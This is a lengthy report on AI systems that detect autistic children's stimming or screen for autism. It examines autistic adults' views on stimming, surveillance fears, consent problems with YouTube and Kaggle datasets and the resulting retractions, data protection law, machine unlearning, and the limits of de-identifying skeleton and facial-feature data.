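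People may also receive no support. The charity Ambitious about Autism cites a 2021 government publication in which about 34% of autistic adults and 46% of parents and carers reported receiving no support at all. A faster diagnosis would not have provided that support. The charity has asked parents about an assessment of a child's strengths and needs, which could replace or accompany the diagnostic route. If schools and clinics offered help based on need, children would depend less on a quick diagnosis, and the access argument for diagnostic software would be weaker.

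### Measuring movements without diagnosing

Researchers who want only to measure movements are addressing a different shortage, the lack of good ways to record them. Matthew Goodwin, one of the researchers behind PRISM, has worked on this since the 2000s. The neuroscientist Ilan Dinstein's group in Israel developed ASDMotion, the detector whose skeleton data the PRISM study examined. Both systems describe a child's movements but do not diagnose autism.

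Albinali, Goodwin and Intille (2009), in *Recognizing Stereotypical Motor Movements in the Laboratory and Classroom*, explain that rating scales, one of the older methods, are subjective and miss differences in the form, amount and duration of movements. The scales ask a parent or teacher for an overall impression of how frequent or severe the movements are. Suppose a child still rocks 30 times a day, but each episode now lasts five seconds instead of 20. A parent who rates how often the child rocks would report no change, although the total time has fallen from ten minutes to two and a half.

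An in-person observer can record more but has trouble tracking fast movements, deciding when an episode starts and ends, and noting what came before it. Video solves much of this because a coder can replay it slowly, but coding it takes a great deal of work. Albinali and colleagues recorded six autistic people for a little over 11 hours in total. Their table of the participants' movements adds up to 1,558 episodes of flapping, rocking or both. One participant had 345 episodes, averaging three seconds each. Two people independently marked the start, end and type of movement in the recordings.

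The researchers wanted to automate this with accelerometers, small motion sensors worn on the wrists and chest. Video software has the same purpose but does not require a child to tolerate a sensor. Either could run far longer than a human observer could watch.

Goldman (2013), in *Valuable videos*, makes a similar case for detailed coding of video by hand. This method lets researchers measure frequency, speed and duration, analyse the results statistically, and return to the same recordings with new questions. Goldman's group used it to find differences between the hand movements of autistic children and those of children with Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder. Goldman acknowledges that questionnaires take less time, suit larger studies and cover more of a child's life.

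Better measurement would be particularly useful in trials of treatments. Parents usually know whether their child is receiving a therapy, and hope can influence their questionnaire answers. A program can count movements without information about which group a child is in. *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours and supporting an autism spectrum disorder* (Sun, McEwan and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI that extracts information from faces and considers its use both in diagnosis and in tracking responses to therapy.

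Errors also tend to do less harm when software only measures behaviour. If it misses one flap in ten, the count is too low, but a researcher who knows the error rate can allow for it. If software wrongly labels a child, the family may face months of worry or lose a chance of support. Measurement still does not show whether a lower count is good for the child. Goldman's coding scheme deliberately leaves out the cause and purpose of a movement, and autistic adults have a good deal to say about both.

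### What stimming does for people

In *‘People should be allowed to do what they like’*, Kapp, Steward and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 autistic adults in England and held focus groups with another 12. Two of the researchers were autistic, and most of the participants were not activists. Participants described emotions that became too strong to contain, often starting with a noisy or unpredictable place or with thoughts they could not quieten. They said that rhythmic movement calmed these emotions. One man, Luke, rotated his wrist and found that his thoughts slowed to the same rhythm. No participant consistently disliked stimming itself, as opposed to other people's reactions to it.

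Stimming could express positive emotions as well as distress. A participant named Rebecca described it as "a release of any high emotion", including happiness and excitement. Two people said that they flapped with open hands and their arms out when happy, but kept their arms lower and closer to the body when upset. Family members could learn to read such signals. Sinead's husband and son knew that she was under stress when she picked at her head. A detector that labels all flapping the same way discards information that relatives use.

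In *It feels like holding back something you need to say*, Charlton, Entecott and colleagues (2021) surveyed 340 adults who stimmed: 160 with an autism diagnosis, 139 who suspected they were autistic and 41 who were not autistic. About 80% of each group had been told not to stim. Around three-quarters of the diagnosed and suspected groups did not always stim in the way they preferred, compared with 35% of the non-autistic group. Many substituted something less noticeable, but all three groups rated the substitutes less helpful for coping with sensory experiences.

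Participants described suppressing their stimming as tiring and distracting. One woman compared it to having a leg cramp but being unable to move, until the cramp was all she could think about. Others became anxious or ashamed, and some held back even when they were alone. One participant had developed a stim of spelling words with her toes inside her shoes, which no camera would detect. Video software would therefore tend to undercount stimming in people who have learned to hide it.

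Neither study represents all autistic people. Kapp and colleagues had no participants with severe intellectual disabilities or minimal language, and they caution that their findings may not apply to children. The participants in Charlton and colleagues' later survey were mostly women, had volunteered online and could complete the questionnaire on their own. The survey was also introduced as a study of whether stimming helps people manage sensory overload, which may have attracted people who thought it did. The software films children, some of whom do not speak. The adults' accounts are still the most direct evidence of what it is like to make these movements, and many participants were recalling pressure that began in childhood.

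### The aim of reducing the movements

Much early work on automatic detection treated stereotypical movements as a problem to reduce. Albinali and colleagues described them as "socially inappropriate and stigmatizing" and said that, when severe, they can interfere with learning and lead to self-injury. They hoped real-time detection would support new classroom interventions to help children and caregivers monitor and cope with the behaviour. In *Convolutional Neural Network for Stereotypical Motor Movement Detection in Autism* (2015), Mohammadian Rad, Bizzego and colleagues went further and called alleviating the movements "one primary target of interventions on ASD". They wanted accurate detectors to guide those interventions and possibly prevent the movements from starting. Goldman also called them "stigmatizing and disrupting motor behaviors".

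Some of these concerns are about the child's welfare. A student who rocks for most of a lesson may miss what the teacher says. Mohammadian Rad and colleagues also had in mind a warning before a meltdown, which might let an adult take the student somewhere quieter. Stigma, however, comes from the people watching. Kapp and colleagues propose changing the environment that provokes distress and helping others to understand stimming, instead of training the autistic person to stop. One of their participants, Rose, had hidden her own stims and taught students to hide theirs if they did not want to stand out. But she described therapy as abuse when it conditions children to stop stimming, because it takes away their means of calming themselves.

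This dispute affects the use of movement counts in trials. If a programme teaches children to keep their hands still, software might record half as much flapping afterwards. The children may be calmer and have less need to flap, they may be as distressed as before but suppressing the flapping, or they may be excited less often. Even accurate software would record the same count in all three cases. A trial that reported the drop as an improvement would need to show separately that the children felt or functioned better.

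A count could equally support the opposite approach, changing the surroundings. If a school dimmed its lights or moved lunch out of a noisy hall, a fall in distressed rocking might show that the change had helped. Researchers would have to be willing to treat the building as the problem, and they would again need some way to tell distress from pleasure.

### Monitoring at school and at home

A program that can watch all day solves the researchers' labour problem, but it also means that somebody could review every movement of the person on camera. Participants in Charlton's survey suppressed stims because relatives or employers had commented on them, and some felt judged even in private. A student who knew that software was reporting each hand flap to a teacher would have another reason to suppress it. Umwelt's web page *Autism screening, surveillance and genetic testing* accepts the clinical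 case for early detection but objects that systems for analysing home videos collect facial data from children. It argues that detection helps only if it leads to support and accommodation.

Recent events in the United States have increased distrust of data collection about autistic people. In April 2025 the federal health department announced a national autism registry but withdrew it after an outcry over privacy and consent, according to the Autism Society's *Closing Autism Acceptance Month Amidst National Discourse* (2025). The next month the department announced a data platform to investigate the causes of autism. *Smartwatches and Applications for Autism* (2025), a policy brief from STPP at the University of Michigan, describes fears of surveillance, gaps in privacy protection and the "erasure" of autism. Wider sharing of health data with private companies, and agreements with law enforcement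 agencies, had intensified those fears.

The disputes were about health records, but they could still undermine video screening because they changed how some people felt about being diagnosed. Truthout's *We Can't Let RFK Jr. Divide Our Autistic Community* reports that many adults who had learned late in life that they were autistic regretted seeking a formal diagnosis, or were relieved that they had not. Families who think a diagnosis will expose their child to monitoring may avoid a tool designed to speed up diagnosis.

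### Research on autistic people's terms

Some people who object want to be partners in the research rather than to stop it. *Responsible Science Isn't Neutral*, an open letter from Autism Answers Back, says that its writers do not oppose science but that researchers too often treat autistic people "as variables in someone else's experiment". *We have so much to offer* (Haar, Brownlow and colleagues, 2024) analysed ten days of online discussions in which 55 members of the autistic and autism communities in Australia gave their views of autism research. Autistic people were among both the researchers and the participants.

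Technology projects have often left autistic people out. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of the people who build human-like AI, notes that roboticists have largely excluded them from the design of robots, which then often repeat dehumanising stereotypes. Studies of whether families would accept AI tools can also leave them out. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* used focus groups with 21 parents of autistic children and 28 health workers. For *A qualitative study investigating caregiver perspectives of an artificial intelligence assistive device*, Perry, Boulton and colleagues (2026) spoke to ten caregivers about a device for the home. Parents are the right people to ask about waiting lists and daily routines, but they cannot say what it is like to grow up under observation.

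Research that starts from autistic people's priorities might lead to different questions. *My Sensory Experiences Tool* drew on 33 qualitative studies and five autobiographies to create a set of cards for discussing sensory difficulties and preferences, including stimming. Movement recognition could follow the same approach. *AXON* uses 2,721 skeleton sequences recorded at home to help interpret the actions of autistic people and others who speak little or not at all. The aim is to understand what they are communicating rather than to diagnose them. This is closer to what autistic adults say about stimming, but it still requires recording people at home who may be unable to say whether they agree.

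### Movements that cause injury

Some repetitive movements hurt the person making them. A child who bangs their head against a wall may need an adult to step in at once, so a policy of leaving all stimming alone would fail that child. Autistic adults generally accept this exception. Participants in the study by Kapp and colleagues did not want stims that injured them, and the study supports treatment for those. A ScienceAlert article that otherwise urges people to let others stim freely recommends encouraging a safer alternative when a stim causes injury or puts someone else at risk. The National Autistic Society adds that when stimming is a response to distress, the person may need help finding and addressing the cause.

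Some stims are harder to classify as harmful or harmless than head banging. In Charlton's survey, 12% of diagnosed adults and 21% of those who suspected they were autistic described painful stims such as picking, biting and hair pulling. None described very severe injury, and they wrote about the stims matter-of-factly, without saying whether they wished to stop or continue. An outsider might class all these stims as harmful.

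Khan and Foroosh propose software that would draw this boundary by alerting a parent only when a movement might cause harm. They cite the studies by Kapp and Charlton and accept that most stimming helps people. To support the system, they created a dataset, HarmAlert4AutisticChildren, with 731 clips from 368 online videos that earlier projects had gathered. They labelled 527 clips "helpful" and 204 "harmful".

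The two computer scientists sorted stimming behaviours into helpful and harmful by reviewing published research, to avoid relying on their own instincts. Most of the evidence for the helpful category came from accounts by autistic adults, and the evidence for the harmful category came from clinical studies of self-injury. They classed head banging, self-hitting, other self-injury and aggressive behaviour as harmful, and the remaining stimming behaviours as helpful. The paper does not mention any clinician or autistic person checking the labels.

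The labels are based on the type of movement, so they do not show whether a particular child was in danger or distress. Spinning would be labelled "helpful" whether a child was doing it happily on grass or beside a staircase. Aggression toward someone else gets the same label as head banging, though it may not be stimming. To argue for urgency, the paper also cites a study in which injuries accounted for 27.9% of deaths among autistic people. That figure covers injuries in general, so it does not show how dangerous stimming is.

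Khan and Foroosh first tested four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, without training any of them on the new clips. The versions labelled between 37% and 56% of clips correctly, while a program that always answered "helpful" would have scored 72%. The researchers reported only overall accuracy, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous episodes the models missed or how many harmless ones would have set off an alarm. The distinction matters because a missed episode could leave a child injured, while a false alarm could prompt a parent to interrupt a movement that was calming the child.

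### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks nobody should record a child's harmless movements will still think so if detectors become more accurate. But each position also relies on factual claims that research could test.

The argument for screening depends on whether flagged children get useful help sooner, and on whether the software frees specialists' time or just sends them more referrals. It also depends on how many children the software misclassifies, and which ones. The software is supposed to close the gap in access, but it would widen that gap if it worked well for talkative boys in California and badly for girls in Laredo.

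Those who want the software only to measure movements need to show that its labels match those of trained observers when it is used outside the laboratory, and that a change in the count corresponds to something that matters to the person. Researchers could test whether the count matters in this way by comparing it with people's own reports of how they felt at the time. With children who cannot give such reports, they might have to rely on signs of distress that a familiar caregiver recognises, which would bring back some of the subjectivity the software was meant to remove.

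Some autistic adults have described how suppressing their stimming harms them, but researchers do not know whether it harms young children and people with little speech as much. The answer could strengthen the case against reducing stimming or narrow it. Research on autistic people's terms would also require at least that the people in developers' videos, or their parents while they are young, knew about the project and agreed to it.

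## Consent for the videos used to build the systems

Many parents who posted YouTube videos of their children flapping or spinning have supplied training data for autism software without being asked. Computer scientists gathered the videos into public datasets, and others have reused those datasets for more than a decade. Some teams have instead recorded children with their parents' agreement, which takes more work and sometimes limits who may use the recordings.

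### Videos collected from YouTube

The best-known collection is the SSBD, which was used to train the hand-flapping detector described earlier. Rajagopalan, Dhall and Goecke (2013), in *Self-Stimulatory Behaviours in the Wild for Autism Diagnosis*, wanted recordings from uncontrolled, natural settings, so they gathered 75 videos that parents and caregivers had posted on public websites.

Users have to download the videos themselves from the links in the dataset. If a parent deletes a video, new users can no longer get it from YouTube, but earlier users may still have copies. It is unclear how many of the original links still work.

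In *Introducing SSBD+ Dataset with a Convolutional Pipeline for detecting Self-Stimulatory Behaviours*, Lokegaonkar, Jaisankar and colleagues (2023) added 35 videos that they found by searching YouTube for phrases such as "Headbanging autism actions in children". Experts at an autism centre in Bengaluru marked the movements, but the researchers report no assessment of the children. Users must accept the dataset's licences before they can use it. The researchers mention no consent from the families and no ethics review, and their paper includes pictures of some of the children.

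In the earlier study of 100 YouTube videos, Fusaro and colleagues counted a child as autistic if the video's title, description or tags included a term such as "autism", "Asperger's", "hand-flapping" or "stimming". They could therefore have counted an excited toddler as autistic because a parent had tagged the video "hand-flapping". The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm the diagnoses because they did not contact the families. Asking for consent would have given them a chance to ask who had diagnosed the child, and when.

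Once a dataset is public, other researchers can use it for new purposes, which is known as secondary use. *Developing a multi-modal dataset for deep learning-based neural networks* (Rashid, Alam and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that includes excerpts from SSBD and is meant to help diagnose autism from facial images. SSBD's creators had chosen the videos for the children's movements. A parent who was happy for strangers to see a video of their child spinning might object to its use in software that looks for signs of autism in the child's face.

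Ethical concerns about making new recordings can also encourage researchers to reuse old ones. Khan and Foroosh, who built the dataset of helpful and harmful movements from online videos, wrote that concerns such as identity protection made it difficult to create a dataset from scratch. Identity protection is also a concern for the children in the videos they reused.

Researchers were still training software on the SSBD in 2026. Jabbar, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning based approach for Behavior classification*, used it to train a system that they hope will send autism risk scores to clinicians. Mondal and Washington (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification*, used it to test how many frames a flapping detector needs. They also trained a separate model for each child on the first four segments of a video and tested it on the fifth.

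Newer projects collect videos from several platforms. For *UniAR*, Xin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered autism-related videos from social media and sorted them into four classes, from "Normal" to "Severe". They note that privacy rules severely limit the sharing of diagnostic text, so their system uses GPT-4o to generate descriptions from images instead. A clinician's notes about a child may therefore be much harder to obtain than a video of the same child.

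### What researchers say about ethics review

Mondal and Washington write that parents or caregivers "consented to post" the SSBD videos and that the study needed no review board approval. Agreeing to post a video is different from agreeing to its use in research, and the child may not have agreed to either.

Jabbar and colleagues call the dataset "entirely anonymized", yet their paper includes sample frames from the videos, and a working YouTube link leads to the child's face and the account that posted the video. They describe the videos as recordings of everyday activity, but write in their limitations section that the children were acting out a predetermined sequence. Later users of a dataset may know little about how it was made.

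Fusaro and colleagues submitted their study to an ethics board at a Boston hospital, which exempted it under US federal research rules. The exemption covered existing records if they were publicly available or if researchers recorded the information in a way that prevented identification. Either condition was enough, so the study could be exempt even though its supplementary table gave each video's web address alongside the child's age, sex and self-reported diagnosis.

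Other researchers have obtained approval before collecting public videos, as a team that included neurodivergent researchers did for *Characterizing Collective Efforts in Content Sharing and Quality Control for ADHD-relevant Content* (2025). Approval does not replace the families' consent, but it means someone outside the project has considered the risks.

### The Kaggle photographs

Children's images can be used to train these systems without anyone checking where they came from. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded pictures of children from websites about autism. He uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of faces to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine-learning data, and labelled half of them autistic and half not autistic. Researchers then used the photographs to train neural networks to tell the two groups apart.

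Springer Nature discovered the problem in 2025 while investigating, for separate reasons, two papers that had used Piosenka's photographs. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the publisher then audited its other publications and planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It decided to remove all but one of them, leaving only the title, authors and retraction note visible. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications, from various publishers, that cited a version of the dataset.

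Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that she was "completely horrified" when she downloaded the photographs. Nobody could confirm which children were autistic without knowing who they were. The children's expressions, the angles of their faces and the lighting also varied, which would make any real facial difference harder to detect.

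Piosenka had already answered similar criticism from a Kaggle user. He said that he had broken no privacy restrictions because the pictures were public, and asked "how can one be more ethical" than to promote early detection and treatment. Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, rejected the first argument, saying that people who put an image online do not necessarily consent to its use in research. Alvares considers the link between faces and autism a valid research topic, but says that studying it requires a large, controlled set of images of children whose diagnoses clinicians have confirmed, collected with consent.

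People kept using the dataset after it was removed. Piosenka wrote in 2022 that Kaggle had taken it down for violating the site's terms, and he later put the files on Google Drive. Springer Nature found two apparent copies that other users had posted on Kaggle. These disappeared after The Transmitter asked Google and Piosenka for comment. In *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, the blogger Smut Clyde (2026) describes another copy that had grown to 3,374 images.

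By March 2026, Springer Nature had completed nearly all of its retractions, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). The engineering institute IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, and Elsevier and PLOS had retracted others. Wiley had retracted two of its three articles that used the dataset, both because of an unrelated investigation in 2023. Dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice.

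Journals have responded differently to similar problems. One Elsevier journal removed an article by Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues (2026, *Removal notice to “Leveraging hybrid model of ConvNextBase and LightGBM”*), partly because it had republished images without evidence of consent. The following month another Elsevier journal, Heliyon, received nearly identical complaints about a dataset but issued only an expression of concern, which Smut Clyde quotes. In both cases the researchers said they had been unaware of the problem.

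The publisher Frontiers retracted two papers in May 2026 because their images came from the internet with no evidence of diagnosis or consent. One *Retraction* (2026) covers a study of face classification, whose researchers disagreed with the decision. The other *Retraction* (2026) covers a paper on robot-assisted therapy, whose researchers accepted the retraction.

*AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health* (Kaur, Singh and colleagues, 2026), published in June in another Frontiers journal, describes a classifier trained on a Kaggle set of 2,936 children's faces, half of them labelled autistic. The set closely matches Piosenka's collection in size and composition. The paper reports a test accuracy of 96.2%. If nobody has verified the labels, that figure measures only how often the classifier agreed with whoever assigned them.

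Tim Kersjes, who leads research integrity investigations at Springer Nature, suggested to MedPage Today that awareness of ethics and privacy may differ between computer science and psychiatry or paediatrics. The publisher automatically checks for problems such as plagiarism and missing trial numbers, but relies on editors and reviewers to ask about a dataset's origins.

The lack of diagnoses matters less for the SSBD, as long as researchers use it only to detect movements. But Alvares's objection about consent applies to the videos as much as to the photographs.

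### Whether public posting gives permission

Piosenka's first argument is also the usual justification for using YouTube videos. A parent who makes a video public expects strangers to watch it, and some parents may post videos to help other families recognise autism. A researcher who counts hand flaps in the video learns only what any other viewer could. Tracing every family would also be slow and often impossible.

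This defence is reasonable for a study that analyses videos where they are and reports only totals. It is weaker for a dataset that other people can download, because the researchers have labelled the child, made the recording easier to find and reuse, and made deleting it from YouTube less effective.

The parent's choice may not reflect the child's wishes. A four-year-old cannot judge how a video labelled "autistic" might affect them at 20. Some of the videos show a child in distress or hitting their head, and the child might later be especially unhappy to find these in a public dataset.

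Piosenka's second argument is that early detection is a good cause. This justifies using the images only if they would help detect autism early, and photographs with unverified diagnoses were unlikely to help. Even if the dataset were useful, it would still matter whether researchers could have obtained similar recordings with consent.

### Collections made with parents' consent

The DE-ENIGMA project recorded 62 British and 66 Serbian autistic children aged 5 to 12 as they learned about emotions with a robot or an adult. According to *Autism Data Goes Big*, the parents of 121 of the 128 children agreed to include their recordings in a shared database. The other seven children took part in the research, but their recordings stayed out of the database. Families who allow their child to be recorded therefore do not always allow wider sharing.

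The database contains 152 hours of interaction. Academic researchers anywhere can apply to use it under a licence that bars commercial and governmental use. A family might be content for a university to study their child but not for a company to build a product from the recordings. But the licence also prevents a firm developing a screening tool from using the data, even if its work might help autistic children.

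The DREAM project recorded 61 autistic children in Romania, aged three to six, during more than 3,000 therapy sessions. A university council reviewed the project's ethics. Billing's *The DREAM Dataset* offers each child's movements, gaze, age, gender and ADOS data for public download, but leaves out the video.

Some consent forms allow later research. *ASD-FEAT* (2026) used videos of infants recorded in clinics between 2009 and 2019. Parents' written consent covered secondary research use of features derived from the recordings, and the public dataset contains those features instead of the videos. PRISM, the study of movement quality, also applied new software to old recordings. Broad permission makes such work possible, but a parent signing in 2009 could hardly have foreseen what software could infer in 2026. A form that names AI analysis and specifies whether a company may use the result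 gives parents a more specific choice.

Parents can also decide about each video separately. In GuessWhat, a mobile game, a child acts out words such as "happy" or "elephant" while the parent holds up a phone that films the child. Parents consent in the app before taking part and choose after each session whether to share the video, according to *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*, so they can withhold one in which the child became upset. The team obtained separate permission for the pictures in its paper. Honarmand and colleagues trained their version of Gemini on GuessWhat videos and on videos that clinical staff recorded at two hospitals in Bangladesh after a parent or guardian had consented.

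Obtaining consent makes collection slower. For *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, researchers obtained parents' consent and filmed children playing with a caregiver for at least three minutes. They scheduled each recording for a time when the child was not tired, hungry or ill. This produced 162 images of 92 children, far fewer than Piosenka's 2,900. However, the researchers knew which images showed the same child and could link them to study records.

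Even with consent, researchers lose some control over data once they release it openly. In August 2026 Bishop received a paper to review and recognised from its abstract that it used brain scans she had published four years earlier. Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026) describes the case as misuse. DE-ENIGMA's application process lets its researchers refuse an unsuitable project, which they could not do if the data were open to download.

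### US research rules and a child's agreement

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to other studies. If a researcher has no contact with the people in a video, the rule applies only when the information is both private and identifiable. Many ethics boards therefore consider public videos to be outside the rule. A 2018 revision also kept an exemption for publicly available information, and this exemption can apply to research about children.

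When a study of children is not exempt, researchers normally need permission from a parent and assent from the child. Assent means that the child actively agrees, and under the regulation a failure to object does not count. An ethics board decides whether the children are able to assent, based on their age, maturity and psychological state, and can waive the requirement in some circumstances.

Consent rules give children more say over videos filmed in a laboratory than over videos downloaded from YouTube. Researchers would usually have to ask a ten-year-old before filming the child hand-flapping, but they might not have to ask anyone before downloading a video of the same child, even though the software might learn exactly the same thing from it.

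Assent is difficult to obtain from toddlers and from children who speak little, but they can still show that they want to stop. For *ASC-emotion*, a dataset recorded in schools, researchers obtained informed consent from parents and teachers and paused a session if a child began to have sensory difficulties. Pausing protects the child during the recording, but researchers still don't know whether the child would accept other people using the video for years, which even a talkative six-year-old might not understand.

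The Common Rule would not have covered Piosenka, who compiled his photographs as a private individual, and it generally does not cover foreign researchers without US funding. Journals and conferences can set stricter conditions for publication, as the retractions show, but by then the dataset has usually been circulating for years.

### Data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about health, which almost certainly includes a recognisable video of a child labelled "autistic". An organisation may use such information only under a limited set of exceptions, including explicit consent and scientific research with legal safeguards.

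Another exception covers information "manifestly made public" by the person it concerns. It may not cover a YouTube video posted by a parent, because the health information is about the child. A researcher could argue that parents act on behalf of young children, but the regulation also says that children deserve specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks.

The research exception is probably a better basis for an academic dataset. It still requires safeguards, such as using no more personal information than the project needs. Researchers who obtain data indirectly must also normally inform the people concerned, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Tracing 75 families through old YouTube accounts might be disproportionate, although messaging each active account would not take long. The GDPR also applies to some organisations outside the EU,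 but whether it covers a dataset compiled in India or Australia depends on the details.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) governs commercial websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule already covered videos of children, and it now also covers biometric identifiers such as facial templates and gait patterns.

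A company must also obtain separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to its service. The FTC has said that disclosing the information to train AI is not integral. The maker of a children's game would therefore need separate consent to give videos of children to an outside developer of autism software. Companies also must not keep the information indefinitely.

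These protections would do little for the children in the SSBD. COPPA covers information that a company collects online from a child, but parents filmed and uploaded these videos themselves. The law also generally exempts non-profit organisations, including many universities. COPPA is more likely to cover a commercial screening app that a child uses directly.

### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

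Deleting a child's video from a dataset does not remove its influence from software already trained on it. During training, each clip slightly changes the network's weights, and later clips change the same weights again, so the model contains no separate record of the child's contribution that a developer could delete.

The surest remedy is to remove the video and retrain the model from scratch. This is feasible for a small flapping detector trained on 75 videos, but would be extremely expensive for a general model such as Gemini. If a developer has only fine-tuned a general model on the child's recordings, they can go back to the original version and repeat the fine-tuning without those recordings. The personal models that Mondal and Washington trained are the simplest case, because each was based on one video and they could delete the whole model.

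Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the effect of particular data with less computation than retraining the whole system. One method divides the training data into groups and trains a separate model on each, so that removing a child's data means retraining only one model. Other methods adjust the trained model's weights to approximate what they would have been without the data, but it can be difficult to prove that this has worked.

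When a parent withdraws consent, the law often does not require researchers to remove all of the child's data. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. US federal guidance lets researchers keep and analyse data they collected before a participant withdrew, as long as they stay within the approved study. A parent may therefore be able to stop further recording but not have existing videos removed.

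When a company has collected data unlawfully, regulators can make it delete the algorithms built from that data as well as the data itself. In 2022 the FTC settled a case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's information without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the information and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that authorities could order the deletion of an AI model developed with unlawfully processed data. A parent who gave valid consent and later changed their mind would have a weaker case for having a model deleted.

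### What a child can claim on growing up

US federal guidance says that when a child in a study reaches adulthood, researchers need that person's own consent to keep using identifiable information about them, unless an ethics board waives the requirement. A child who was five in a video from 2012 would be 19 in 2026, and the oldest infants in the recordings behind *ASD-FEAT* are approaching adulthood. The requirement no longer applies if the researchers hold only data that they cannot link to a person, and it does not apply to YouTube studies that were exempt from the start.

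In Europe, the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their data. The regulation says this right is particularly relevant to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks, and that they can use it as adults. A research group can refuse if erasure would make its work impossible or seriously impair it. A group would find that hard to argue for one of the 110 videos in the SSBD and its extension, unless it had to preserve the exact dataset so that others could check a published result.

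A person can make such a request only if they know they are in a dataset. The SSBD's users never needed to contact the families, so someone might discover their inclusion only by recognising pictures from a childhood video in a paper. They could then ask the journal to remove the pictures, which publishers are able to do. When Frontiers retracted the paper on robot-assisted therapy, it also removed potentially identifiable data to protect the participants.

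## Whether removing faces and images protects a child's identity

Research groups that record children with their parents' consent often cannot share the videos, because viewers could recognise the children. Some groups instead share data extracted from the video, such as skeletons that trace the child's movements. They describe these data as de-identified, meaning that names, faces and other direct identifiers have been removed. Data are anonymous only if nobody could realistically link them back to the child, which is a much harder standard to meet.

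### Why researchers share data and why video is hard to disguise

One clinic rarely sees enough children to train software that works elsewhere, and teams that test on private recordings cannot compare results. *MMASD* (2023) responded to this problem with a public dataset drawn from the play therapy of 32 autistic children. The dataset contains 1,315 samples, stored as skeletons and optical flow, with ADOS scores but no video. Aslam and colleagues later ran their stereotypy detector on 453 of these samples, from 22 children they had never filmed.

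Blurring a child's face in a home video leaves other identifying details, such as the voice, the living room, a brother or sister, a school jumper and perhaps a parent calling the child's name. Removing the face and all of these details would also remove much of what researchers want to study, such as where the child looks and how they respond to their name. If a parent has posted the same video online, someone could match the blurred version to the original.

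Researchers sometimes call such videos de-identified anyway. Aslam and colleagues use the term for all their datasets, including clips from the SSBD's YouTube videos, and conclude that their study needed no ethics review. Yet they used each clip's source video to tell the children apart.

### Skeletons

The Israeli group that built ASDMotion also released ASDPose, the skeleton data used to develop it. They made ASDPose from videos of 319 clinical assessments of 241 autistic children aged one to eight, whose parents had signed consent forms (Barami, Manelis-Baram and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Analysis of Stereotypical Movements in Videos of Children With Autism*). Software located 17 joints on each person in each frame and tracked each skeleton through the video. Trained students then watched all 580 hours of footage and marked 7,352 stretches that contained stereotypical movements.

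The release omits the video, which would show the child's face, clothes and surroundings. It keeps joint positions, which reflect the child's body proportions and movement. It also includes demographic information, ADOS-2 scores for every child, and cognitive and language scores for most. Anyone who matched a skeleton to a particular child could therefore learn a good deal about that child's development.

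Skeletons retain enough information to detect many movements. ASDMotion detected 92.5% of the stereotypical movement in a rechecked set of test clips, although about a third of what it flagged was something else. However, because the video is withheld, outside users of ASDPose cannot rewatch clips to correct labels, as Barami and colleagues did for many of their original ones.

Other skeleton datasets contain more than skeleton data. According to its repository page, Billing's DREAM dataset leaves out video and "other personal information", but it includes ages and ADOS data. *Three dimensional dataset combining gait and full body movement of children* (2020) covers 50 autistic and 50 typical children, and its public files also include colour videos of nine children with severe autism.

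Small groups make identification easier even without video. According to *MMASD+* (2024), which reused the MMASD recordings, the 32 children came from local schools, services and advocacy groups, and only five were girls. If the data recorded sex, a neighbour who knew that a particular girl had taken part could narrow the search to five children.

### Features from faces and voices

A 17-point skeleton cannot show whether a child is smiling. *ASD-FEAT* preserves more social behaviour by releasing facial measurements instead of pictures. It covers 1,886 three-minute play sessions with 318 children, recorded at up to six ages between 6 and 36 months. For each frame, it gives the positions of 68 points on the face and 56 around the eyes, along with estimates of gaze direction and facial muscle movement. A neural network also produced the numerical summaries of images and motion included in the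 dataset. The researchers also withheld the original audio, birth dates and recording dates. They chose a face model with relatively few points partly because a denser one might make children easier to identify.

The release does contain a mel spectrogram of the sound, which records the strength of 112 frequency bands 200 times a second. Speech synthesisers routinely generate speech from spectrograms with about 80 bands, so someone might be able to reconstruct some of what people said in the room, including a child's name. The researchers argue that the spectrogram's limited detail substantially reduces the risk of recognising a speaker, but they report no test of this.

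Their fully automated system used these features to detect looking, smiling and vocalising, then estimated from those behaviours whether the child was autistic. Its accuracy was 76.2% and its AUC was 0.82. When trained coders identified the behaviours from the videos instead, the figures were 81.3% and 0.88. The difference shows how much performance was lost by replacing the coders, but not how much was lost by withholding the video, because the researchers report no equivalent system trained directly on the video.

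The paper is inconsistent about privacy. Its datasheet says re-identification is, to the researchers' knowledge, "infeasible with current techniques", but its impact statement says privacy risks persist. The researchers kept each child's sessions together when dividing the data for training and testing, because splitting them "would let the classifier identify individual children". Recognising the same child in two sessions does not reveal a name, but the release links each child's sessions with a code, so anyone who could name the child in one session would also have the others and the final diagnosis.

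### Training without pooling the recordings

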